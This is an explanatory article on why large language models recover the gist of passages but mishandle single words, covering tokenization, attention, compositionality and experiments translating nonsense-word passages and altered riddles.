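# Why language models grasp whole sentences yet fail on single words

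## How a language model reads a sentence, and what counts as understanding a word

A large language model is a computer program that produces text by repeatedly predicting the next small piece. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on such models. These models often interpret a whole sentence or passage well but get a particular word in it wrong, sometimes even an ordinary one.

Two experiments from 2026 show models making sense of a whole sentence but mishandling a change to a single word. In *The unreasonable effectiveness of pattern matching*, Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas (2026) took an unpublished text and replaced most of its nouns, verbs and other specific words with made-up strings. One sentence became "He dwushed a ghanc zawk". Given the surrounding passage, which was just as full of made-up strings, a model turned this into "He dragged a spare chair". The original was "He dragged a second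 chair". In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) altered riddles written in plain English. In one old riddle, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and rides out on Friday, which is possible because Friday is his horse. The researchers changed the last word to "Monday", which removes the puzzle because three days after Friday is Monday. When riddles were altered in this way, models often still treated them as trick questions.

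So one model can interpret "zawk", a word with no meaning, as a chair, while another can overlook "Monday". Even the successful translation preserves the gist (the overall situation) but gets one detail slightly wrong, since a spare chair isn't quite a second chair.

### From letters to tokens

A language model receives text as tokens, which are usually words or pieces of words, rather than as letters. A separate program, the tokenizer, first cuts the text into these tokens. *Language Model Behavior* (Chang and Bergen, 2024) gives the example "This is preposterous!", which a tokenizer might cut into "this", "is", "prepo", "ster", "ous" and "!".

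No list of whole words could ever be complete, because people keep coining new ones. Most current models get around this with byte-pair encoding. It starts from single characters, finds the two neighbours that occur together most often in a large body of text, joins them into a new unit, and repeats this many thousands of times. The finished list typically holds 50,000 to 200,000 tokens (Barolo, 2026, *From Tokens to Agents*). Common words get their own token, while rarer ones are split into pieces. Because the splits depend on frequency, the pieces need not mean anything, as "prepo" and "ster" show.

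Each token on the list has a number, and the model gets only the numbers. A person looking at "strawberry" sees ten letters, including three r's, while a model gets one number or a few. A number like 8392 doesn't show how its token is spelled. According to Barolo, this is why models, until recently, could not count the r's in the word.

### Embeddings and attention

The numbers are only labels, so the model replaces each one with an embedding, a vector (list) of hundreds or thousands of values that it learned in training. Tokens that appear in similar contexts get similar vectors.

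Kennington (2026), in *A Primer on Computational Semantics for Artificial Intelligence Systems*, shows the idea with simple counting. The method starts with a few common words, such as "boil", "sugar", "data" and "function", and records a 1 for each that occurs near the word of interest and a 0 for each that doesn't. "Apricot" and "pineapple" both occur near "boil" and "sugar", so they get the same row of digits without anyone telling the program what a fruit is. "Digital" and "information" occur near "data" and "function" and share a different row. Language models learn their vectors by prediction instead of counting, but words that occur in similar contexts still get similar vectors. As a side effect, the vectors for "Friday" and "Monday" are presumably close, because the two words occur near almost the same words, even though a riddle can depend on the difference between them.

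Researchers also use embeddings of whole texts to measure how close two texts are in meaning. This score, called embedding similarity, is usually the cosine of the angle between the two texts' vectors, and it is 1 for identical texts. Lupyan and Yang (2026) scored translations of nonsense passages this way in *The Astonishing Ability of Large Language Models to Parse Jabberwockified Language*.

One fixed vector per token is not enough, though. "Bank" starts with the same vector whether the text is about rivers or money. The mechanism that adjusts it is called attention, and it works roughly like this:

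1. From each token's current vector, the model computes three new ones: a query (what information would be useful here), a key (what information this token offers) and a value (the information itself).
2. To update "bank", the model multiplies the query of "bank" with the key of each token it can draw on, entry by entry, and adds up the products. This gives one score per token.
3. It rescales the scores into weights that are positive and sum to 1.
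4. It adds up the values, each multiplied by its weight, and adds the result to the vector that "bank" already had.

With weights *w* and values *v*, the new vector is the old vector + *w*₁*v*₁ + *w*₂*v*₂ + … . If "river" has a weight of 0.6, its value makes up a large part of what is added to the vector for "bank". Models run many of these computations in parallel, each with its own learned way of producing queries, keys and values, and repeat the whole operation in each of a dozen to more than a hundred layers. Attention by itself doesn't account for word order, so the model also adds information about each token's position. In chatbots, each token's vector is updated using only that token and the ones before it.

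A word can have a large or small effect on how a language model processes the rest of a sentence. Training determines how much weight the word gets, but nothing in the model's arithmetic guarantees that it will get enough when the answer depends on it.

### From "The dog" to "walked"

Chang and Bergen use the sentence "The dog walked" to illustrate prediction. Suppose the text so far is "The dog". The tokenizer splits these seven characters, counting the space, into two tokens, "The" and "dog", and passes on a number for each. The model looks up an embedding for each number and adds the token's position. In each layer, attention mixes some of the vector at "The" into the vector at "dog", and a small network then transforms each vector separately. After the last layer, the model converts the vector at "dog" into a probability for every token on its list. "Walked" and "barked" might each get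 a few per cent, and "democracy" almost nothing. The program picks one token, say "walked", adds it to the text and repeats the process on "The dog walked".

The model makes its prediction from the vector at the last position. An earlier word can change the prediction only if attention carries information about it to that position. So a model's internal vectors can contain a fact about a word that never shows up in what the model writes.

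Training uses the same procedure on text whose next token is already known. The penalty for each prediction is −log *p*, where *p* is the probability the model gave to the token that came next. In Barolo's example, a model might give "participants" 8% after "The study found that". If "participants" is the next word, the penalty is about 2.5 (using natural logarithms). If the model had given it 50%, the penalty would be about 0.7. Over trillions of tokens, the training program adjusts the model's internal numbers to reduce the penalty.

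When the model generates text, the program usually picks each token partly at random, weighted by the probabilities, so the same question can get different answers. A single screenshot of a chatbot's mistake is therefore weak evidence. Fascendini and colleagues asked every model each riddle ten times.

### Instruction tuning and reasoning mode

A model with only this training is called a base model. It continues a question as it would any other text. Instruction tuning trains the model further on examples of requests paired with good responses, so that it answers questions. Developers usually then train it on human preferences between alternative answers.

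In reasoning mode, the model writes out intermediate steps before it answers. Each token gets only one pass through a fixed number of layers, so a model that must answer immediately can do little computation on a hard question. Writing out steps gives it more passes, and it can use the results of earlier steps because they are part of the text. Developers train models to do this by rewarding correct final answers to problems in mathematics, coding and logic. In some models, the user can set how much reasoning to allow.

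Some of the contrast between the chair and the cowboy could come from whether the models used reasoning. Lupyan and Yang found that on nonsense passages, base models cannot do the task, instruction-tuned models without reasoning do it badly, and only reasoning models succeed. Fascendini and colleagues ran all nine of their models with reasoning mode off. A fair comparison would have to use the same reasoning setting in both tests.

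### Building a meaning or matching a pattern

The classic account of what a system should do with words is compositionality, the principle that the meanings of an expression's parts, and the way they combine, determine the meaning of the whole. Nefdt and Potts (2024), in *Compositionality*, explain it with "the kitten sleeps quietly". The meanings of "the" and "kitten" combine into one meaning, those of "sleeps" and "quietly" combine into another, and a function applied to these two gives the meaning of the sentence. This would explain why anyone who understands "the kitten sleeps", and knows how puppies relate to kittens, also understands "the puppy sleeps".

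On this view, every word contributes to the meaning of the sentence, so if "Monday" replaces "Friday", the new word's meaning enters the calculation, however familiar the rest of the sentence is. Context is still a problem for the principle. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that opponents point to expressions whose meaning seems to depend on the speaker's intentions or the setting, although their parts show no such dependence.

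The other tradition starts from how language is used. Kennington traces it to the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, for whom language was use in context, and to the linguist J. R. Firth, who held that you know a word by the company it keeps. Embeddings put Firth's idea into numbers. The two traditions are compatible in principle, since a system could learn what words mean from the words around them and then combine those meanings by rule. But a system that learns from use can also learn whole phrases and sentence patterns, so it may not always need to build meaning from the parts.

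Linguists call such learned units constructions. Goldberg (2003) defines them as "stored pairings of form and function", and they range from single words through idioms to abstract sentence patterns. "She baked him something" implies that she meant to give it to him, although "bake" has nothing to do with giving. In *Usage-based constructionist approaches and Large Language Models*, Goldberg attributes this to frequency. "Give" is the verb in roughly half of all English sentences with this pattern, so the pattern itself has come to imply a transfer.

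Goldberg's other example is the verb "hazard", which is followed by "a guess" about half the time. As a result, "hazard a particular percentage" suggests guessing even without the word "guess". A pattern can therefore supply a meaning that none of its words carries. This is very helpful when the words are nonsense, but probably less so when somebody has changed a word on purpose.

The nonsense experiments depend on a related distinction, between content words and function words. Content words are nouns, main verbs, adjectives and adverbs, and they carry most of a sentence's specific meaning. Function words are grammatical words such as "the", "of", "if" and "not". In "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", made-up words replace the content words, but "He", "a" and the ending "-ed" still show that a male person did something to a thing in the past. Function words can matter just as much to what a sentence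 claims, since leaving out a "not" can reverse it.

Nefdt and Potts distinguish between a system that actually combines word meanings step by step and one whose answers merely come out as if it had. Either system would give the right meaning for a memorized phrase like "better late than never". They think that models do seem to combine meanings this way in at least some instances, which leaves open how often they do and what happens when a familiar pattern points to a different answer.

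### Three meanings of "understanding a word"

People who say that a model does or doesn't understand a word can have quite different abilities in mind.

One part of understanding a word is knowing what it means. A researcher can test this by asking for a definition or a translation, as with "zawk" and "chair".

Understanding a word can also mean registering how it changes its sentence. The natural test is to change only that word and check whether the answer changes as it should. The cowboy riddle is a test of this kind. A model that fails it could probably still name the day after Sunday, so asking it to define "Monday" would not reveal the problem.

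The last is knowing which letters the word is made of, which a researcher can test by asking for a spelling or a count.

People can also use a word correctly without knowing what it means. *Examining form-based linguistic productivity in people and large language models* (2026) describes experiments in which people learned an invented verb, "blorked", from the sentences it appeared in. In the first experiment, only five of forty participants could identify any meaning for it. One participant had concluded that white things blork red things but still couldn't think of a similar word. More people found a meaning in the second experiment, but there was no evidence that finding one helped them carry the verb over from active to passive sentences.

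People can also understand a word without knowing how it is spelled. Children understand spoken words before they learn to read, as Kennington points out, and many languages have no writing system. For people who can read, though, spelling contributes a little to meaning. English words beginning with "gl", like "glitter" and "glow", often have to do with shining, and readers use such patterns when they see an invented word. *Pseudowords as probes* (2026) finds that language models show little sensitivity to these patterns.

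For a model, the three abilities also depend on different things. It learns what "strawberry" means from the words around it in millions of texts. It learns the spelling indirectly, for instance from text that spells the word out, because the token number doesn't contain it. Whether the word affects a particular answer depends on how the model's layers process that sentence. A model could therefore describe a strawberry perfectly but miscount the r's in the word. Another could count them correctly but still give advice about strawberries when a well-known strawberry recipe has been changed to say "raspberries".

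## Four explanations of the asymmetry and what each predicts

Researchers disagree about why a model can get the gist of a passage and still miss a word in it. There are four main explanations:

- **Shallow pattern matching:** models reuse surface regularities of text, such as which words tend to follow which.
- **Rich pattern matching:** models weigh many weak clues at once, which works better for the gist than for single words.
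- **Missing composition:** models lack dependable rules for putting the parts of a sentence together.
- **Lost access:** models have the information about the word, but the way text goes in or answers come out keeps them from using it.

### Shallow pattern matching

*On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots* (Bender, Gebru and colleagues, 2021) gives the best-known version of this view. It describes a language model as a system for "haphazardly stitching together sequences of linguistic forms" from its training data, using statistics about how the forms combine, "but without any reference to meaning". In the title, "stochastic" means that chance plays a part.

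One explanation starts from the idea that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Training text contains only the forms. Someone in a kitchen can connect "the kettle is on" to a kettle, while a model has only the words and the other words that tend to occur near them. So it can learn which forms go together, but on this view it never learns what they mean.

Bender, Gebru and colleagues argue that the output makes sense because readers supply the meaning. People understand each other by working out what the other person believes and intends, and they do the same with any fluent text, even if nobody meant anything by it.

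If that's right, part of the asymmetry could come from how people read. A reader may give a model credit for a fluent paragraph without checking much of it, whereas a wrong word is easy to spot once someone compares it with the original. Coherent text around a mistranslation could also hide the signs that something is wrong. Israeli police arrested a Palestinian man after a translation program turned his Facebook post, "good morning" in Arabic, into "attack them" in Hebrew. That post was only a short phrase, and Bender, Gebru and colleagues worry that readers would have even less reason to suspect an error in a longer, coherent passage.

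They also propose exposing the problem by removing accidental cues from a test. Suppose the right answers in a reading test contain "not" more often than the wrong ones. A program could score well by picking answers with "not", but its score would collapse if the test were balanced so that the word was equally common in both. Futrell and Mahowald (2026) report a real case in *How linguistics learned to stop worrying and love the language models*, where a simple program that only counts short word sequences does fairly well on parts of a widely used grammar test. Altering the cowboy riddle has a similar effect to balancing a test, because it keeps the familiar wording but breaks its link to the familiar answer.

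The nonsense passages are the biggest problem for this explanation. No training text contains "He dwushed a ghanc zawk", so a model has nothing to repeat. Lupyan and Yang argue that a parrot couldn't manage such a translation even if it had read the original, because almost none of the original's content words remain to match.

A defender of the parrot view could reply that word order, endings and function words are also forms, and that a model might learn very abstract statistics about them. That seems right, but a system that can use such statistics to recover "chair" from "zawk" is not much like a parrot.

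### Rich pattern matching

Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas agree that language models match patterns but don't consider this a criticism. They build on Goldberg's 1995 book on constructions. Even a construction with a gap limits what can fill it. For example, "jog ___ memory" accepts "her" or "Bill's" but not "envelope's". A bare sentence frame gives only a vague meaning, but several together can narrow it a lot.

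Lupyan and Yang illustrate this with "He lorped it on the molp". In that sentence alone, "lorped" could mean put, laid, hung or stacked. If the sentence begins "There was nowhere else to leave the car, so", "lorped" almost certainly means "parked", and a molp may be a curb. Working this out takes both grammar and some knowledge of what people do when they can't find a parking space.

The researchers call the process constraint satisfaction and trace it to the psychologist David Rumelhart, a leading connectionist. Connectionists modelled thinking with networks of simple connected units, the forerunners of today's language models. Each clue makes some readings more likely and others less, and the system settles on the reading that best fits all the clues. The surrounding words can help even when they are nonsense. When the researchers blanked out a word in "my BLANK and I", models filled in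 "partner" or "spouse" in one passage, but "dog" became one of the answers in a nonsense passage about training a dog.

People do something similar. A reader can make out a blurred word in a sentence even if the word would be illegible by itself, and can read "yuo cna raed tihs" because it is close enough to something familiar. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas think the same habit causes mistakes. Nearly all the adults in their studies could say what makes a number even, yet people often mistook 798 for odd, presumably because it starts with two odd digits.

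A toy calculation shows how weak clues add up. The numbers are invented for illustration, and models may not compute anything like this. Suppose a nonsense passage is equally likely to be about law, football or cooking. It contains eight clues, such as a particular preposition or a word that keeps coming back. Each clue is twice as likely in a passage about law as in one about football or cooking. The clues are also independent, meaning that within a topic, one clue doesn't make another more or less likely. Each clue then doubles the weight of "law" relative to the other two topics:

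P(law) = 2⁸ / (2⁸ + 1 + 1) = 256/258 ≈ 99%

One clue would give only 50%, four would give 89%, and eight would be almost enough to identify the topic.

Now suppose the passage has a gap for a noun, and twenty legal nouns fit it equally well. The chance of picking the right one is 1 in 20. More clues about the topic don't help, because they raise the weight of all twenty nouns by the same factor, but a clue that made some of the nouns more likely than others would. So even a model that used every clue perfectly would almost always get the topic right and the noun wrong.

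Something like this seems to happen in practice. Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas tested models on a passage about American federal law that used a rule on hearing aid labels as its example. The models recovered the legal argument, but none ever mentioned hearing aids. One wrote about cigarettes instead, which fits the argument just as well.

The calculation overstates the evidence because real clues overlap. Two words that usually appear together count for less than two separate clues. If the eight clues were really four clues counted twice, the figure would be 89% rather than 99%. The calculation also assumes that models work out the topic before the words. Lupyan and Yang say they don't know whether models work in that order or start from small patterns and build up to the topic.

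### Missing composition

This explanation is older than language models. Fodor and Pylyshyn (1988) used it against the connectionists in *Connectionism and Cognitive Architecture*. They start by observing that anyone who understands "John loves the girl" also understands "the girl loves John", a property they call systematicity. Native speakers always have it, but someone who learned English from a phrase book might know how to say that Granny's cat is on Uncle Arthur's mat without knowing how to say that Uncle Arthur's cat is on Granny's mat.

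Fodor and Pylyshyn explain this by saying that people build sentences and thoughts out of parts that they can rearrange by rule. A connectionist network instead learns associations, whose strength depends on how often things occurred together. Such a network could learn one sentence about John and the girl without learning the other.

They make an exception for vocabulary, which people learn piece by piece. A person can know "cat" without knowing "deciduous conifer". So their argument is about whether a system can work out what a word does in a new sentence, not whether it knows what the word means.

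One of their examples comes very close to the asymmetry. Suppose a network represents a sentence as a set of features, with no structure connecting them. "John loves Mary and Bill hates Sally" becomes this set:

{John-agent, loves, Mary-patient, Bill-agent, hates, Sally-patient}

"John loves Sally and Bill hates Mary" produces the same set of features. The network would represent the gist, that there are four people and that some love and some hate, but not details such as who loves whom. Adding more specific features, such as "agent of a loving of Mary", solves the problem for this sentence, but then the network needs about as many features as the language has sentences.

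Today's language models also receive each token's position, so the two sentences are different inputs. How reliably the models use that difference is an open question.

The psychologist Gary Marcus made a related argument about rules in *Rethinking Eliminative Connectionism* (1998). He points out that people who hear "if glork then frum" and then "glork" can infer "frum", even though they have never heard of a glork, because the rule works for anything that fills the slot. The small networks he trained generalized modestly near their training examples but failed badly far from them. In *This one important fact about current AI explains almost everything*, he argues that the same is true of today's generative AI.

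Lake and Baroni (2017), in *Generalization without Systematicity*, turned the argument into an experiment. A person who learns a new verb, "dax", immediately understands "dax twice". A system could do the same with a rule like this:

translate(*x* twice) = translate(*x*) translate(*x*)

A learner that knew a general rule for combining verbs with other words would only need to learn what "dax" means to understand it in new phrases. The networks in an earlier study were excellent at new mixtures of familiar pieces, but they almost never managed to combine a verb like "jump" with other words if they had seen it only by itself. *Rearranging the Familiar*, a follow-up from 2018, explains that these networks relied on similarity between words and hadn't learned a vector for the new verb that resembled the vectors of known verbs. An apparent failure to combine words can therefore start with how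 the network represents one of them.

It is unclear how much of this still applies, because Lake and Baroni tested recurrent networks, an older and much smaller kind, and trained them mainly on commands in a miniature language with 13 words. Fodor and Pylyshyn allowed that a network could implement a system of rules, in which case the rules would explain the behaviour and the network would be the hardware. Small networks have since learned exact rules. Grunewald (2023), in *Against LLM Reductionism*, describes one trained on a form of addition in which sums start again from 0 at 113. It first memorized the training answers, then much later learned a general method and got nearly all the new sums right too. The strongest version of this explanation today is therefore that training on ordinary text doesn't reliably produce general rules, even though a network can have them.

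### Lost access

People can give a wrong answer even when they have the knowledge to get it right. Rumelhart and James McClelland pointed out that people struggle with sentences like "The man the boy the girl hit kissed moved", and took this as a reason to doubt that unlimited rules are essential to human thinking. Fodor and Pylyshyn replied that the listener knows the rule but runs out of memory. As evidence for this kind of limit, they noted that people often do better with more time, more motivation, or pencil and paper, none of which teaches them any English.

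The same could be true of a language model, where information about a word could get lost in at least two places. The first is the input, since even a model that has learned the spelling of "strawberry" has to retrieve it before it can count its letters. The second is the path to the output, since a model may encode "Monday" in an early layer without that information reaching the prediction.

Futrell and Mahowald show that a model's raw output can be misleading. GPT-2, a model from 2019, gives the ungrammatical "Snails died the old" a probability of about 2⁻⁴⁹ and the grammatical "The ancient crustaceans expired" about 2⁻⁵⁵, which is 64 times lower. The grammatical sentence is less probable because its words are rarer, so the gap isn't evidence that GPT-2 is ignorant of grammar. A fair test changes one thing at a time. After "The keys to the cabinet", a model that has learned the grammar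 should give "are" a higher probability than "is". On such sentences, GPT-2 gives the right verb the higher probability in all but a few cases. Futrell and Mahowald recommend controlled comparisons like this, together with direct study of a model's internal states.

This explanation can be used to excuse any mistake, because someone can always say that the model had the answer internally but failed to produce it. It needs positive evidence, such as the same model answering correctly when only the format of the question changes. A probe (a small classifier trained on the model's internal activations) can also help, but it sometimes finds information that the model never uses.

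### Unrecoverable, overridden and inaccessible words

With the twenty nouns, the word was unrecoverable because nothing in the input settled which noun it was. "Monday", however, appears in the riddle, so if a model gives the old answer, a familiar pattern has overridden the word.

Another toy calculation, again with invented numbers, shows how this can happen. Suppose a model reads the cowboy riddle up to its last word, and everything matches the old version. At this point the odds are 200 to 1 that it is the old riddle. Then comes "Monday" instead of "Friday", and the model treats this as evidence of 50 to 1 against the old riddle:

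200/1 × 1/50 = 4/1

The odds are still 4 to 1 for the wrong reading, which is a probability of 80%. Before "Monday", that probability was 99.5%, so the word did have an effect, but not enough to make the right reading more likely.

Either of two changes would fix this. The odds would be 5 to 1 for the correct reading if the model gave "Monday" a weight of 1,000 to 1, or if the riddle were less famous and the starting odds against that reading were only 10 to 1. Neither change would help with the twenty nouns, where the model lacks information.

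Starting odds of 200 to 1 may be reasonable, because many people who type out an old riddle with one word different have probably misremembered it. Correcting "Monday" to "Friday" is a bit like reading "yuo" as "you". But "Monday" changes the riddle's answer, whereas a typo usually doesn't change the intended meaning.

Information about a word is inaccessible when the model has it but can't use it to answer. This may be true of the letters in "strawberry". If so, a different format should help, such as typing the word with spaces between its letters so that each letter gets its own token. More context about fruit or a less familiar word wouldn't help.

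An overridden word and an inaccessible one can lead to the same answer. In either case, a model might correctly report that the riddle ends with "Monday" and then explain that Friday is a horse. One way to tell them apart is to look at the probabilities of the answers. Changing an overridden word should still make the old answer somewhat less likely, as in the toy calculation, while changing an inaccessible one should make almost no difference.

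### What kind of pattern?

The phrase "pattern matching" doesn't predict much by itself. A model that matches the wording of the old cowboy riddle will answer the altered version by saying that Friday is a horse, while one that matches the pattern "arrive on one day, stay three days, leave three days later" will get it right. Grunewald complains that people who call models "just" pattern matchers mean different things by it. The phrase also suggests claims that need their own evidence, such as that models only memorize or that they can't handle anything unlike their training data.

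*Characterizing Pattern Matching and Its Limits on Compositional Task Structures* (Chang, Park and colleagues, 2025) precisely defines pattern matching as treating two phrases as interchangeable because swapping them never changes the answer in the training data. Suppose, in an invented example, that Ann's mother and Bob's aunt are the same woman, but this fact is missing from the training data of a program that answers questions about them. In that data, questions that differ only in these two phrases always have the same answer. For example, Ann's mother and Bob's aunt were both born in Leeds, and both are dentists. If the program has also seen that Ann's mother drives a van, it can use pattern matching to answer that Bob's aunt does too.

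Two fragments are equivalent if swapping one for the other left the answer unchanged in at least *k* observed contexts (here, *k* = 2) and changed it in none. The coverage of a training set is every input that can be reached from a training example through a chain of swaps between equivalent fragments. Pattern matching in this sense can't give a reliable answer outside the coverage.

Chang and colleagues then trained small models on artificial two-step questions with random answers, so that other strategies would be of little use. Accuracy outside the coverage stayed at chance. Inside it, the models learned faster when there were more shared contexts. The researchers also proved how much data a learner of this kind needs. With *n* different tokens, the number of training examples must grow roughly as

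*n*^(2.5 − 0.5/*k*)

For *k* = 2 the predicted exponent is 2.25, and the measured value was 2.26. Doubling the number of tokens therefore takes almost five times as much data. Making the model about twenty times larger didn't change the exponent.

This definition predicts that a pure pattern matcher can't learn negation as a fully general rule. The rule that "not" turns a true statement into a false one holds for every statement, including ones nobody has written yet, but a pure pattern matcher has evidence only for statements inside its coverage. Chang and colleagues suggest this could be why language models have had trouble with negation.

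But real language gives models other ways to generalize. They can learn that a property holds for all inputs, such as that the order of two numbers doesn't matter in addition. They can also take an operation learned in one position and use it in another. A model that succeeds outside the coverage must be doing something of this sort. Working out the coverage of trillions of words of ordinary text would be extremely hard, though, so researchers studying large models have to rely on rougher tests.

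### Predictions for five kinds of test

The table lists what each explanation predicts in its simplest form. Only some of these predictions appear in the original texts, and the rest are inferences from the arguments in those texts.

| Test | Shallow pattern matching | Rich pattern matching | Missing composition | Lost access |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nonsense words | Fails on unpublished texts | Recovers the gist; more context helps | Recovers the topic but confuses who did what | Improves when the model can write out steps |
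| Altered familiar text | Gives the old answer | Gives the old answer if the text is famous and the change looks minor | Fails when the change affects how the parts relate, even in unfamiliar text | Reports the changed word correctly but doesn't use it |
| Negation | Treats sentences with and without "not" alike | Fails when other clues outweigh "not" | Fails in new or nested sentences | Internal states register "not", but the answer doesn't reflect it |
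| New combinations | Fails when the wording is new | Gets gradually worse as combinations become less familiar | Fails when only a general rule would work, even if every part is familiar | Succeeds with more steps or a clearer format |
| Letters | Right only for words whose spelling people often discuss | Better for common words; wrong counts are close | Can spell the word but not count or locate its letters | Succeeds when each letter is a separate token |

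Altered riddles aren't very good for choosing between these explanations, because all four can account for a model giving the original riddle's answer. Nonsense versions of unpublished texts are better for separating shallow from rich pattern matching, since shallow matching predicts failure and rich matching predicts success. The letter test is especially useful for checking lost access. Putting spaces between the letters of "strawberry" doesn't teach a model to count, so if the spaces fix the answer, the model could already count and the input format was the obstacle.

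Results from reasoning mode are harder to interpret. If a model gets the cowboy riddle right only after writing out the days, the extra steps may have brought out something it had already registered. They may also have let it work step by step through a rule it couldn't apply all at once, or given "Monday" more weight by repeating it.

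## Translating passages whose content words are nonsense

Lupyan and Yang tested models on more than 150 passages whose content words had been replaced with nonsense, and the models often translated them successfully. If models only reused surface regularities, they should fail at this when the original text is unpublished. The results are harder to interpret for single words, because a model can get a word wrong simply by guessing badly at something the text no longer contains.

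### How the researchers made and scored the passages

A program labels each word in a passage with its part of speech and splits it into a stem and an ending, so "walked" becomes "walk" and "-ed". It then replaces the stem of every content word with a random nonsense string and puts the ending back. For example, "A boy walked into a store" becomes "A throse clirsed into a ghoathe".

The strings come from a database of English-like non-words. Lupyan and Yang chose ones that closely resemble few or no real words, so treating "ghoathe" as a misspelling doesn't help a model much. A long word can get a short string, and a short word a long one, but each string always stands for the same word within a passage. Everything else stays in place, including articles, pronouns, prepositions, most auxiliary verbs (such as "can" and "must"), punctuation, capital letters and numerals.

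The main test used 150 passages averaging 557 tokens, with fifty each from podcast transcripts, film and television screenplays, and fiction. The researchers tried several models from OpenAI and Google and a few open models, but the main results are for GPT-5.1 with a medium amount of reasoning.

The researchers told the model that nonsense words had replaced English ones and asked it to translate the passage into regular English. They instructed it to ignore any resemblance to real words and to be specific instead of writing "something", "someone" or the nonsense word itself. So a model that could not work out what "ghoathe" meant still had to name a place. After each translation, the researchers asked for a one-word English gloss of every nonsense word in the passage.

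They scored the passage and the words separately. For the passage, they computed the embedding similarity between the original and the translation. A vague translation might be fairly close to any text of its kind, so they also compared each translation with a random original from the same genre. For the words, they took the cosine between the FastText word vectors of the original word and the model's gloss.

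### What the passage scores measure

The average similarity between translation and original was .59, against .43 for the random comparison. Individual passages ranged from .34 to .99. If an unrelated text of the same genre scores .43 and a perfect copy scores 1, the average translation covers a little more than a quarter of the distance between them. The difference between the two averages is far too consistent to be luck. A translation's similarity to its own original was almost unrelated to its similarity to a random one (*r* = .05), so the closer translations weren't just more generic.

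It's less clear what a score of .59 means. Lupyan and Yang found that the measure behaves as expected below .30 and above .70. In between, a translation with the right gist and many wrong details scores about the same as one with the wrong gist and a few right details. They say the second case is rarer. But the average falls in this middle range, so the scores alone aren't enough to show that models keep the gist and lose the details. The researchers plan to measure gist and details separately.

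One of the paper's examples shows how misleading a middling score can be. In the original sentence, an old mare grazing in a little pasture nips at the short grass as if it couldn't be as good as what she might find by walking around. When the model saw only this sentence, in nonsense form, it wrote about a woman pacing in a small room and shouting at the main door, which scored .37. When it also saw the text that follows, which contains 225 nonsense content words, it wrote about a young person playing near a path and running about, which scored .64.

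The second version is at least set outdoors. Both versions keep the comparison between what is close by and what she could get elsewhere, which makes sense because much of that comparison is in words the program left unchanged, such as "as if", "under her" and "could not be". But the horse, the pasture and the grass are missing, and the score is still higher than the average for whole passages. Scores for sentences and passages may not be strictly comparable, but a score of .64 clearly doesn't guarantee that a translation is about the right thing.

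The example comes from a test of how context affects translation, in which the model received some passages one sentence at a time, in separate requests. Scores rose as the model was given more text, and later sentences helped it translate earlier ones. Although the extra sentences were also nonsense, each had its own grammar and ruled out some topics.

### Which words the model recovered

Passages with better word glosses also tended to have better translations. The correlation was .43 for screenplays, .52 for spoken language and .56 for fiction, so the two scores share between 18% and 31% of their variation (the squared correlation). A passage can therefore be translated well when many of its words are glossed wrongly, or badly when many are glossed correctly. Some of the mismatch probably comes from the measures, since both are rough and a one-word gloss can't capture everything in a sentence.

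Verbs, adverbs and numbers were among the easiest words to recover, as were a few auxiliary verbs missing from the list of words to keep. Nouns, foreign words and conjunctions were the hardest. Most conjunctions stayed in the text, so the model presumably had to guess only less common ones like "although".

The best-recovered individual words include "thank", "think", "know", "guess", "want" and "tell". These verbs appear in distinctive contexts. Few verbs other than "thank" fit well in "___ you for", and only a limited group fits in "I ___ that he". The text contains much less information about which noun is missing, since a sentence about a pasture can have the same grammar as a sentence about a kitchen. The difficulty of recovering nouns therefore doesn't necessarily mean that models are bad at them.

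"Think", "know" and "guess" are on this list and are common in conversation, yet the podcasts were significantly harder to translate than the other two genres. This is probably because these words carry very little information about the topic. A model could correctly infer that someone is thinking, guessing and wanting without identifying what the podcast is about. It would then get the words right and the gist wrong, which is the opposite of the usual asymmetry.

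Words that appeared several times in a passage were easier to gloss, whether or not they were common in English. That fits the idea that a model combines many weak clues, since each appearance puts the word in another sentence frame. Passages with a larger share of function words also got better translations, with similarity rising by about .07 for every ten percentage points.

### Replacing every content word with BLANK

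The nonsense strings still provide one useful clue, because a model can detect when a string repeats. Lupyan and Yang removed this clue by replacing the stem of every content word with "BLANK". The passage about American federal law then begins "In the BLANK BLANK, BLANK BLANK has BLANK over any BLANK BLANK's BLANK".

When Lupyan and Agüera y Arcas gave this passage to Gemini 3 Pro, it wrote "In the United States, federal law has precedence over any state government's authority". Its example was a law about warnings on cigarette packages, while the original's was about hearing aid labels, but both laws were in Massachusetts.

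The legal passage was not an isolated case. Across the 150 passages, the average score with BLANKs was statistically indistinguishable from the average with nonsense strings. The scores with BLANKs varied more, however, as some texts became impossible to recover and others came out much better than they had with nonsense strings.

Every other change the researchers tried made the translations worse. They replaced auxiliary verbs with nonsense as well, then both auxiliary verbs and prepositions. They put one version in lower case and removed its numerals, and removed all punctuation except full stops from another. Small grammatical words and marks apparently matter more than being able to tell the unknown words apart.

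This is hard to reconcile with the finding that repeated words are easier to gloss, since removing the repetition should then hurt. Perhaps it did hurt in some passages but gains in others made up for it, which would fit the wider spread. Random strings might also mislead a model slightly even when it is instructed to ignore how they look, and "BLANK" avoids that. Or the similarity score may be too coarse to reflect a few more wrong nouns as long as the topic is right. The averages don't show which explanation is correct.

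### Decoding the text or recognizing it

"Massachusetts" is a suspiciously good guess. A row of BLANKs gives no reason to choose it over the other 49 states, so the model must have learned it in training, either from general knowledge about American law or by seeing this passage or one like it.

Cybernetic Forests' *Unreasonable Effectiveness*, a newsletter post about the experiments, offers an explanation along these lines. The Supremacy Clause of the US Constitution puts federal law above state law. According to the post, the structure of the clause's wording survives the substitution and is enough to recover the content. The passage actually explains the principle in plain English rather than quoting the clause, but people have explained this principle many times, and their explanations may well have a recognizable structure.

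Some independent evidence suggests that function words can help identify a source. In *A Stylometric Application of Large Language Models* (2025), researchers trained models on the works of individual authors and used them to tell the authors apart, then repeated the test with either the function words or the content words masked. Models that saw only content words distinguished authors less well than models that saw the full texts, and the researchers concluded that both kinds of word contribute to an author's signature. If so, a novel might remain recognizable after most of its vocabulary is removed.

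This almost certainly happened with *Great Expectations*, which scored .99. The model translated "My skelt's swoaf frurg being Strizz" as "My father's family name being Pirrip". Nobody could infer "Pirrip" from "Strizz", so the model must have recognized the book. It still recognized the book with the BLANKs but not with any of the other changes, which suggests that it relied on details like capital letters and punctuation.

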